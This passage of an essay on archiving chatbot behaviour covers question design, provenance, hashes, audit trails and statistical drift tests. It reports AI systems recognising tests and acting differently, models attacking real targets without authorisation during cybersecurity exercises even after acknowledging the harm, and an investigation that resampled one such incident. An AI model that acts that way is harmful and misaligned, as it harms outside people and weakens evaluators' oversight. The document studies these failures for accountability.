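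The Internet Archive now holds both the answers in Ask Me Twice and the shared chats that 404 Media reported on, which its crawlers picked up. A catalogue should keep the two apart, because only the shared chats show what real people asked and received. The chatbots in Ask Me Twice were responding to an archivist.

### The app and the developer interface

AI Watchman uses APIs because they are easy to automate, but most people use an app. To approximate the ChatGPT app, Dai and colleagues counted a text as refused if either the GPT model or the moderation filter rejected it, since earlier research suggested that the app combined the two. This is a reasonable guess, but outsiders cannot inspect the software to confirm it, and Cantor and colleagues found large differences between apps and APIs when they tested suicide-related questions.

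Even a small difference in hidden context can affect a chatbot's answers. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that performance on standard test questions varied when the current date in the system prompt changed, although a check had classified none of the questions as depending on the date. If an app inserts today's date into every conversation, an archive that sends the same question each morning is sending a slightly different input each time.

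Asking through the app is feasible on a modest scale. Oleg Vasilyev, an independent researcher, did this for *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. For 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations rated 40 presidential actions and 15 imaginary reforms twice a day, each time in a fresh temporary chat. Each prompt covered a whole list, so 600 prompts produced 16,500 judgments.

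The series revealed three changes that left little or no trace in the apps. Mistral's judgments shifted in the middle of the month, when its chat interface also changed, and did not return to their earlier level. Both settings of Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. Vasilyev could connect the changed judgments to the changed cutoff only because the daily prompts included questions to the Claude models about their cutoff and the current date. Adding a few such control questions to any prompt set would take almost no effort.

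The study also shows how easily a "fixed" question can change. Both runs on a given day listed the items in the same order, but the order changed the next day. Judgments made a day apart differed more than those made on the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely reason, since one more day of news could hardly change the judgment of an old policy. An archive should therefore keep the order constant or ask each question in its own conversation.

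Archivists would probably do best to collect answers from the app, which is what the public sees, and to send a small part of the prompt set through the API as well. If the two series diverge, something has changed in the software around the model or in the model version behind it.

### Public questions and recognisable tests

The data from the Dai, Cen and Vasilyev studies are all published, so others can check the results and continue the series. But a provider can also improve its chatbot's answers to the published questions without improving its answers to similar ones. This can happen unintentionally, because a published question may end up in the text that a company gathers to train its next model.

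Keeping the questions secret offers limited protection, because the provider receives each question when the archive asks it and can log it. An archive that repeats a question every week for a year sends it to the provider 52 times, and the question is fully secret only the first time.

The company or the model may also recognise the test. A request to repeat thousands of words doesn't look like ordinary use, especially when one account sends 3,121 of them. The company could route that account to a different model, or the model could respond differently because the request looks like a test.

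An archive could make its questions harder to spot by using ordinary wording and irregular timing. It could also ask volunteers to put a random selection of the questions to the same app from their own accounts, using temporary chats to keep stored memory out. If the archive's answers differed more from the volunteers' answers than those differed from one another, it would have reason to suspect special treatment. This would reveal whether the provider treats the archive's account differently, but not whether the model recognises the questions, because the volunteers would be asking the same ones. Detecting that would require comparing the model's answers to the archive's questions with its outputs in ordinary use.

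### Questions that age

Fixed questions lose relevance, but replacing them interrupts the series. Cen and colleagues therefore separated questions whose answers should stay the same during a campaign from those whose answers might depend on events. They also added 32 baseline questions from standard test collections. A shift in the stable answers probably means that the model or the software around it has changed, while the news may explain a shift in only the event-dependent answers.

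Cen and colleagues' survey found both gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some of these changes coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. Cen and colleagues note that fixing the questions prevented them from following up on a strange answer or searching for wording that produced the worst behaviour.

A text can also become a less reliable test over time, even if it is still current for readers. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused to repeat a Wikipedia article because the article described events after the model's training data ended. A later model whose training data covers those events may repeat the article. The refusal rate would then fall even though the company's policy on the subject had not changed.

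Statistical offices face a similar problem when a product in a price index disappears from the shops. One solution is to record the prices of the old product and its replacement together for a while. An archive could likewise ask both old and new questions for a time before dropping the old ones. Suppose that during this overlap, 10% of answers to the old questions contain errors, compared with 15% of answers to the new ones. If the rate for the new questions later falls to 12%, the chatbot has improved, but joining the two series without adjustment would make its error rate appear to have risen from 10% to 12%.

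### Combining fixed, rotating and withheld questions

No single list of questions can be stable, current and unfamiliar to the provider at once, but an archive can combine three lists. The sketch below is for four chatbots.

| Part | Questions | Schedule | Runs of each question | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 200 | Weekly | 20 | From the start |
| Rotating part | 300 | Weekly | 3 | When introduced |
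| Withheld part | 300 new ones each time | Monthly | 1 | After use |

The core questions show how answers change over time. Asking a question twenty times a week would give a fair chance of detecting a large shift in its answers. The rotating questions cover elections, disasters and new laws, and each new question overlaps with the one it replaces for a few weeks. During a fast-moving event, the archive could ask some of these questions daily, much as the Internet Archive captures some web pages daily.

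The withheld part tests whether results from the core still apply to questions the provider has not seen. This works only if the two parts are alike at the start, so the archive could write about 3,800 questions under one scope, choose 200 at random for the core and use the other 3,600 once each over a year. It does not need to repeat the withheld questions because they are used to estimate an average, and 300 different questions give a better estimate than 15 questions asked 20 times each.

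If errors on the published core questions fall from 12% to 4% over the year while errors on the withheld questions fall only from 12% to 11%, the provider has probably fixed its answers to the published questions, or trained on them, without improving the system much in general. If both rates fall to 4%, the improvement is real. With 300 answers, a 12% error rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, so the comparison would detect a large discrepancy but not a small one.

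If the archive publishes the withheld questions after use, outsiders can judge whether they were fair. The archive could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list before asking any of them, to prove that it did not choose the questions to suit the results. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list.

The whole scheme would produce about a million answers a year. They would cost roughly $5,200 at half a cent each, the price that *The Dice Roll Method* assumes for API answers of limited length. Long texts cost much more (5 to 7 cents per article for GPT-5 in AI Watchman), and collecting answers from apps would take extra staff time. Reading the answers would probably be the largest expense, since checking just 1% of them at two minutes each would take one person about 340 hours a year.

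## What must be kept: the output, its context or the model

The third premise is that a reader can later examine a capture as it was. The text of a chatbot's answer is simple to store, but anyone who relies on it years later, perhaps in a court case, has to know where it came from and whether someone has altered it. To understand why the chatbot gave that answer, they need much more than the text.

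### Authenticity, provenance and fixity

Archivists call a record authentic if it is what people say it is, such as the homepage that a candidate published on 1 October. Provenance is the record's history, including who made it, how, and who has held it since. Fixity means that the stored data have not changed. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition of fixity information as whatever can verify whether an object "has been altered in an undocumented or unauthorized way".

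Archives usually check fixity with a hash, the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint that an archive could publish for its withheld questions. A program calculates the hash from a file's contents, so an archive can calculate it when the file arrives and again years later, then compare the two results.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but it doesn't prove that the record is authentic. Anyone can make up a conversation with a chatbot, save it and calculate its hash.

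Aturban and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why the distinction matters. In December 2017 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid apologised for insensitive posts on an old blog. The following April, Reid and her lawyers claimed that someone had tampered with the blog, or with the Internet Archive's copies of it, and fabricated content. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Independent evidence that the copies had not changed since they were made would have strengthened that denial, but it could not have shown whether someone had altered the blog before the archive copied it.

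### Pages that never existed as shown

A web page usually consists of many files. The browser first fetches a text file that describes the page's structure, then the images, style sheets and scripts that this file refers to. A typical desktop page required 76 requests in 2022, according to a survey that Aturban and colleagues cite.

A crawler may collect those files minutes, months or years apart. When a reader opens the archived page, the replay software uses each file's capture from the right moment or, if there is none, the one closest in time. It labels the whole page with the date of the main text file. A weather page could therefore combine a morning forecast with an evening radar picture, and the label would not show the difference.

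*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) tested whether archived pages were complete and whether their parts could have appeared together on the stated date. It compared two rules for choosing among captures, and pages built from one archive with pages built from several. Only about one page in five met both conditions. Taking missing files from other archives made pages 3.1% to 4.1% more complete on average, but made their dates less consistent.

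The result is often less serious in practice than it sounds. A logo from the wrong year does no harm if the logo never changed, though a picture that updates constantly may be wrong after a few seconds. A historian looking for a candidate's written promises can usually ignore both images.

Chatbot answers that cite web pages have a similar weakness. If an archive saves only the answer, a reader who follows its links a year later will see the pages as they are then. An accurate summary of a page that has since changed may look like an invention. The archive needs to save the cited pages at the same time as the answer.

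### Hashes that don't match

Aturban and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use hashes to check archived pages. They downloaded 16,627 pages from 17 public web archives 39 times each between November 2017 and January 2019. They used an automated browser so that scripts would run as they do for a human reader. For each download, they calculated one hash covering the page and all its parts, excluding material they expected to change, such as the archives' own banners.

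Only 1,920 pages (11.55%) gave the same hash at every download, while 2,670 gave a different hash each time. About 40% of the pages had changed by the second download, on 18 November 2017.

Scripts caused many of the differences. A script is a small program that runs in the reader's browser, where it can load or alter parts of the page. One archived page had a script that chose its header picture at random from three files, so readers saw different versions of the page even though the archive had stored everything correctly.

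Opening an archived page could also change it. When the researchers opened one page on 17 November, an image was missing. Their request prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live web, so it was there the next day. Another archive used an outside service that disguised email addresses differently each time to prevent spam.

The changed hashes for nearly nine-tenths of the pages don't show that archives have corrupted them. A new header picture changes a hash as much as rewritten text does, and the stored WARC files may be unchanged. Hashes work well on those files, but most archives don't let the public download them, so outsiders can check only what the replay software shows. According to Aturban and colleagues, ordinary changes in replay can be impossible to distinguish from malicious ones at a large scale.

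Stable hashes aren't a sign of good copies either. The archive in the study with the most unchanging pages saves little or no JavaScript, and its pages replay poorly.

The random header illustrates a choice that an archive of AI behaviour also faces. An archive that keeps the picture records what one visitor saw. If it keeps the script and all three pictures, readers can find out what visitors might have seen, but not what any particular visitor did see. Similarly, a chatbot's saved output records what it said on one occasion, while the saved model lets readers find out only what it might have said.

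### What an AI record needs

A plain transcript avoids most of the problems with replay. It is a single file that runs no scripts, so its hash will match as long as nobody edits it. Deciding what the file should contain is harder.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank deploys BankGPT, a chatbot that answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank has trained an outside company's model further on its own customer service transcripts, connected it to a catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules, and added filters. It offers the chatbot to some customers first. Months later, a customer complains that BankGPT recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

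Suppose the customer is self-employed and the mortgage requires a regular salary. The customer has a screenshot of the recommendation. Each row below assumes that the bank lost one item and kept the rest.

| Missing item | Question the bank can't answer |
|---|---|
| Request | Did the customer ask for a recommendation, or only how this mortgage works? |
| Earlier turns and stored memory | Had the customer mentioned being self-employed? |
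| System prompt | Had the bank instructed the model to ask about income first? |
| Model version | Did the approved version write the answer, or a later one? |
| Settings | Was the temperature high enough to make odd recommendations more likely? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the model look up the eligibility rules, and did the lookup work? |
| Retrieved documents | Did the rules it received mention the salary requirement? |
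| Time | Did the conversation take place before or after an emergency fix? |
| Filters applied | Did a filter remove a warning that the model had written? |
| Output | What exactly did the customer read? |
| Hash with a trusted timestamp | Could someone have edited the record after the complaint? |

The missing item can change who appears to be at fault. If the catalogue had left out the salary requirement, the model may have summarised bad information correctly. If a filter deleted a warning, the model gave better advice than the customer received. An auditor who could see only the displayed answer would blame the model instead of the filter, so the archive should keep the text from before and after filtering.

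Ojewale and colleagues also want the record to cover people's decisions. Their audit trail is a dated log of technical events, such as a new model version, and of approvals and exceptions, with the name of whoever authorised them and the reasons given. For BankGPT, the log would show whether the risk committee had approved the chatbot to recommend mortgages or only to explain them. In archival terms, the log extends provenance from the individual answer to the service that produced it.

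How much technical detail to keep depends on the purpose. Ojewale and colleagues aim to keep enough to tell when a change in configuration might explain a change in results, and they do not ask for every minor setting. That is sensible for a bank investigating a complaint. Someone who wants to rerun the same exchange needs more detail, because an omitted setting could change the result.

An outside archivist can't collect most of these items. Web archiving tools can save what the browser sends and receives, which covers the request, the displayed answer, the time and any citations. The system prompt, the filters and often the exact model version stay on the provider's servers. An outsider's record should mark those fields as unknown, because a blank field for filters could suggest that there were none.

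### Making later changes detectable

An ordinary hash protects one file. To protect a whole log, Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 501. An auditor can find the mismatch by recalculating the hashes from the beginning.

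The chain offers little protection against whoever controls the log. The bank could alter entry 500, recalculate every later hash and present a new chain with no breaks. It could also delete the last hundred entries, since a shorter chain is still consistent. To prevent this, the bank has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it does not control.

A trusted timestamp is an outside record of this kind, and it shows that a hash existed by a certain time. Aturban and colleagues describe OriginStamp, a service that collects hashes from its users, combines them into one hash each day and puts the result into a Bitcoin transaction. The users' files never leave their computers. A bank could do much the same by sending its latest hash to a regulator or a library every evening. A hash made with a common method is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the customers.

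After that, the bank could not secretly rewrite the day's log. It could still have entered something false before sending the hash, or left out an exchange. The timestamp also doesn't prove BankGPT wrote the text. For stronger evidence, the provider could digitally sign each answer when it delivers it, so the customer's copy could later be checked against the bank's.

Privacy makes this harder. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal text as possible in the audit trail, and their demonstration software stores hashes of requests and responses, with only an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that an exact copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the answer from it. If the bank deletes its full logs and the customer has only a screenshot, an investigator would have to retype the answer exactly, down to the spaces, for the hash to match. So the full text must be kept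 somewhere, under stricter access rules.

The proposal still needs testing in real organisations. Ojewale and colleagues built working software, but they demonstrated it on invented cases and left studies of real auditors to future research. They also caution that a log records the order of events but doesn't establish that one caused another. If complaints began the day after a new system prompt took effect, the timing would be a good reason to suspect the prompt, but not proof that it caused them.

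### Searching old transcripts again

A transcript can be valuable even if nobody can run the model again. In 2026 Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

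Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

If Anthropic had deleted the January transcripts after six months, it would probably never have discovered the fourth incident. The first search failed because it didn't include the right transcripts, so a good catalogue matters as much as storage. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that misses almost half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in ten.

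### Keeping the model itself

Digital archivists face a similar choice with old software. They can convert a document to a modern format, or keep the original program and run it on an emulator, which is software that imitates an old computer. Emulation lets readers use the program as well as see what it produced. Aturban and colleagues mention a web archiving project that emulates a browser inside the reader's own browser to show archived pages without rewriting them.

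The closest thing a language model has to an original program is its weights, the numbers set by training that determine the score of each possible next token. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise protects these models from routine deletion, but it does not give outside researchers a right to run them, and it could lapse if the company failed. When a company publishes a model's weights, any archive with enough storage can keep its own copy.

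An archived model is much more expensive to run than to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, the same space as 100 million exchanges at 20 kilobytes each. Running it would fill the memory of at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Someone also has to maintain software that can run it after the original chips have gone out of production.

Even then, the archive would not have restored the service. An old computer game is usually complete on its disc, but a chatbot service relies on many things outside the weights. Suppose the bank keeps BankGPT's weights for ten years. To repeat the customer's conversation, the bank would also need the old system prompt, catalogue and filters, and the software that connected them. Without the old catalogue, the model might recommend a mortgage based on rates from 2036. Keeping the weights of the outside company's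 original model would not be enough either, because the bank's further training changed them.

A service with web search is harder still to restore, because part of its context came from a search engine and websites that have since changed. The archive can save the pages the model retrieved in one conversation, but if the restored model searches for something else, there may be no old result to give it.

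### What resampling adds

Resampling means running a saved request and context through the model again, usually many times. In the mortgage case, the bank could repeat the exchange 200 times. If BankGPT recommended the unsuitable mortgage in 190 of the runs, other customers in similar circumstances would probably have received the same bad advice. If it did so in only two, that would suggest the error was rare.

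Resampling can't show what the model said in the original conversation. If none of the 200 runs produced the disputed recommendation, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the customer's screenshot might be genuine. Reproducing the recommendation would show only that the model could have made it.

An investigation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows another use of resampling. In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of the nine, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating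 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%.

The transcripts did not settle why the model had attacked. In the worst run, it had stated that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise, so it may have made an honest mistake. If that fully explained the attack, the model should have stopped once it had better information.

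*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the context. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their earlier work with a summary, because the full record would become too long. The investigators generated such a summary from the transcript just before a key step in the attack. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

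They let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied responses to its tool calls, so the model could not affect anyone. In separate runs from the same point, they asked the model directly about the target and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the investigators added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

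These results are strong evidence against the model having attacked only because it lacked information. An explicit prohibition made a large difference, but evidence about the victim had no detectable effect. Nobody could have learned this from the original transcript, because the model never received the extra information in that run. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

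The gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so resampling in a simulation can't fully recreate the original conditions.

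The investigators had unusually good access. They could read the models' full written reasoning and switch off the filters for cybersecurity requests, and they had agreed terms with Anthropic for sharing unredacted transcripts. They also started only a few months after the incident, when they could still run the model. A historian repeating the experiment in 2040 would need the saved context, the weights and a working imitation of the tools.

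Researchers can sometimes learn about a failure by rebuilding the situation around the model. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) selected 56 representative incidents involving AI agents and rebuilt 55 of them. In six of the replications, the outcome varied between repeated runs. The control conditions produced no harm in 600 sessions. In a set of ten replications, a model the original products did not use caused harm in four. This suggests that some failures depend heavily on the tools and instructions around a model and can recur with a different model. A rebuilt incident is a new experiment, so it can't replace a record of the original.

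### Choosing what to keep

The options differ in what they can prove and in the trouble they create for whoever holds the records.

| Kept | What it can show | What it can't show | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and output | What the system answered, if the provenance is sound | Why it gave this answer, or how often it would | Collecting and describing captures | Readers may misunderstand an answer without its context |
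| Full exchange, including context | What the model received, and which tools and filters acted | How often the same context leads to this output | Detailed logging, redaction and access control | Exposure of private conversations or trade secrets |
| Full exchange and a working model | How often the output recurs, and which changes to the context affect it | What happened in an exchange that nobody recorded | Specialised hardware, old software and skilled staff | Theft or misuse of the model |

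For an individual complaint, the full exchange is usually the best record to keep. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling place, the election office will want to know whether the address came from the model or from an outdated web page. For a large survey of answers, requests and outputs are enough for an outside archive, as long as it labels the unknown context.

The third premise therefore holds for the text of an exchange, which an archive can preserve more exactly than most modern web pages. It holds for the context only if someone with access to the provider's systems records it at the time. Keeping the weights can't make up for a lost context, because a researcher would have to guess what input to give the model.

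Keeping a working model matters most when a failure is unexplained. One preserved copy of each version can serve every exchange that used it. The archive doesn't have to hold the weights itself, and a library may be a poor place for them, because stolen weights can't be recalled and a thief could run the model without the provider's filters.

The provider could instead keep the weights and deposit their hash with the archive, along with hashes of the system prompt, filters and serving software. Years later, an auditor on the provider's premises could recalculate the hashes to check that the files had not changed. Before retiring the live service, the provider should also run a set of saved exchanges through both the service and the preserved version. If the two behave differently, engineers can look for the missing part while the original is still running.

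## Telling a change in behaviour from chance variation

The fourth premise is that a reader can compare captures from different dates. If two captures of a candidate's homepage have different wording, the text has usually changed between them. A chatbot's answers vary even when the system stays the same, so an archive has to compare the distributions of answers from each date, using only samples.

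### Four reasons for a difference

Suppose an archive puts 500 election questions to a chatbot in March and again in June, and refusals rise from 10 to 20. The rise could be chance, because an unchanged system can refuse a question on one run and answer it on another. The provider may have retrained or replaced the model, or kept the model and changed the context, for example by rewriting the system prompt, adding a filter or switching to a search tool that returns different pages. Or the archive may have changed its own method, perhaps by moving from the app to the API or by updating its software to count more phrases as refusals.

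To users, a changed context can look like a changed model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company traced the complaints to three changes in the product and said these had not affected the API or the model's weights. One was an instruction in the system prompt to write less, which hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. An archive that collected answers only through the API would have missed all three changes.

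A setting can also hide a change in the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested them on unrelated topics such as accepting human oversight. One model reasons before answering by default, and its answers barely differed from those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An archive that tested the model only with reasoning on could easily have reported no change.

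Changes in method are easy to overlook when the method relies on a model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested the same API name twice, two months apart, and report a "complete reversal in behavior". An unannounced update to ChatGPT is the most likely explanation. But another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, and the researchers accessed it through an outside service. If Kimi K2 had changed too, ChatGPT would have been responding to a different simulated user.

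### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute over such a comparison concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of each model the same questions, at a temperature of 0.1. These are some of the GPT-4 results from a later, expanded version of the paper.

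| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that runs once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Passes medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The first version of the paper covered fewer tasks, and some headlines presented it as proof that ChatGPT was getting stupider. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that two choices in its test design explained much of the apparent decline. All 500 numbers in the maths test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version still almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite", so a test using only primes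 would show a collapse in accuracy. The code test counted a program as a failure if the model put formatting marks around it, which the June version consistently did.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers and scored the code again without the extra text. The code result reversed, but the maths result still showed a large drop. This may be because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the new test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The match may be a coincidence, but scoring 84% doesn't require much ability to test for primes.

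GPT-4's behaviour had certainly changed. In March it answered the maths questions with an average of 638 characters of reasoning, and in June with about four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but distinguish behaviour from capability, which is what a model could do with a suitable prompt. In *Scientific American*'s *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. An archive of behaviour can leave that question open, but it has to describe the change accurately, and "began to put formatting marks around its code" is a much better description than "got worse at programming".

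Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone could remove the formatting marks and score the stored code again. Testing composite numbers required new queries, which were possible only because OpenAI still offered both versions. Researchers can rescore an archive's saved answers when they find a fault in the scoring, but they can't ask a withdrawn model better questions.

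The study also checked how much the answers varied by chance. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the opinion questions differently from the March version. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so chance alone can't explain the 27%. Kaplan calls this kind of comparison a null test and recommends it for every study of drift.

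### How large a difference chance can produce

For a change in a rate, such as refusals, the usual test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates on the two dates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the rate for both dates combined. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When nothing has changed, z still falls outside that range about 5% of the time.

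In the election example, refusals rise from 2% to 4% with 500 questions on each date, which gives an inconclusive z of about 1.9. With 1,000 questions on each date and the same rates, z is about 2.6, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Behaviour may have changed even when the result is inconclusive. The data from 500 questions are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate to a rise of 4.1. Even if the archive had counted 10 refusals on both dates, the true rate could have risen by about 1.7 points, nearly doubling. Kaplan therefore wants any report of "no change" to state how large a change the test could have missed.

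A high z makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't help choose between the other three. For example, z could be just as high if the archive's software had started to count more phrases as refusals.

### Comparing the answers question by question

The formula for z assumes that the archive drew separate questions for each date. Archives that repeat a fixed list should use a paired test, which compares each question's results on the two dates. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the questions whose result flipped. If the system hasn't changed, a flip from answer to refusal is as likely as the reverse.

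The same totals can lead to different conclusions. In both rows below, the chatbot refuses 10 of the 500 questions in March and 20 in June.

| Refused on both dates | Refused only in March | Refused only in June | Chance of a split at least this uneven if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 9.9% |

In the first row, the chatbot still refuses most of the questions it refused in March and now refuses 12 more, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. In the second, it refuses an entirely different set of questions each time, so its refusals look much more erratic and the rise is weaker evidence of a change.

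Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a typical test, where a model gets half the questions right and a tenth of the results flip, ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Using their own statistical test, they find that a drop of only 0.79 percentage points in one compressed model's accuracy was very unlikely to be due to chance.

To save money, they also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. That makes sense for an engineer checking whether a compressed model has got worse, but an archive should be more cautious. Without those questions it couldn't estimate the overall refusal rate, and a question that has never flipped may do so under a future policy.

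If the archive asks each question several times, it can calculate the change in each question's refusal rate and then average those changes. Twenty runs of one question still count as only one question in the analysis. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each test question but treated each set of six as a single unit, because answers to paraphrases tend to resemble each other.

### Drift from one release to the next

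A paired test is possible only if someone has kept the result for each question. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) kept only totals for *The Moving Target*. They tested three successive generations of four families of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, fairness and safety. They used five tests of 200 questions each and asked the questions with three different prompts.

Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. To estimate how much of that change might be due to chance, the researchers simulated models whose true scores stayed the same, and got an average change of 2.22 points. Nearly half of the observed changes were declines. Qwen's score on the truthfulness test rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

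The simulation treated the results as independent, although every model had answered the same questions. That probably matters little for the average, because 8.00 is far above 2.22. It matters more for a single comparison, such as Yi's fall from 41.8% to 39.8% on the truthfulness test. A paired test could have shown whether that fall was likely to be due to chance, but nobody can run one on the published results. Fan and colleagues have since changed their software to save each answer.

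Some of the drift may also come from the scoring. One of the three prompts asked for reasoning first, and the software took the last option letter in the response as the answer. Responses were limited to 64 tokens, so a wordier model might have reached the limit before giving its answer.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a score for one version shouldn't be applied to the next release. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested. But it is weak evidence of how much a commercial chatbot changes between announced releases, because they studied no closed services and every change they measured was a move to a new, openly published model.

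### False alarms in 52 categories

AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues' fortnightly monitor of refusals, groups its topics into 52 categories. If nothing had changed, an archive that tested each category separately at the 5% level would still produce an average of 2.6 false alarms per round (52 × 0.05), or about 68 a year for each system. A reporter who looked only at the alarms would see an apparent policy change almost every fortnight.

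The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each category is tested at about the 0.1% level. But this makes real changes harder to detect. In an average category of 60 articles, six that flip from an answer to a refusal are enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level, if none flip the other way. At the stricter level it takes 12, or a fifth of the category.

An archive that runs each question many times can also split its runs. With 20 runs on each date, it can search for changes using ten runs from each date and check whatever it finds in the other ten. On average, 0.13 false alarms per round would pass both tests, or three or four a year. Rerunning only the later date isn't enough, because if the earlier capture happened to contain unusually few refusals, comparing the new runs with it could easily produce the same false alarm again.

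Checking repeatedly over time causes the same problem as checking many categories. If an archive tests for a change every week and stops as soon as it finds one, it will eventually find one by chance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, batch by batch, that the old and new answers come from different distributions. If the distributions are the same, the gambler can't expect to profit, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and report a change when the gambler reaches $20.

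In tests on models whose safety training had been removed by further training, the method detected almost 80% of even the mildest changes within 2,000 samples, with false alarms below 5%. An auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes too small to matter. But the method needs fresh answers from both the old and the new system. An archive would have to take the old system's answers from its store, so it should save more than it needs at the time.

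### When the change happened

Captures from 1 June and 15 June can show that a system changed, but not on which day. They can also miss a temporary change. The instruction that made Claude Code worse was in use for four days, from 16 April until Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. A fortnightly test would have had about a 29% chance of falling in that period, and a weekly test about 57%.

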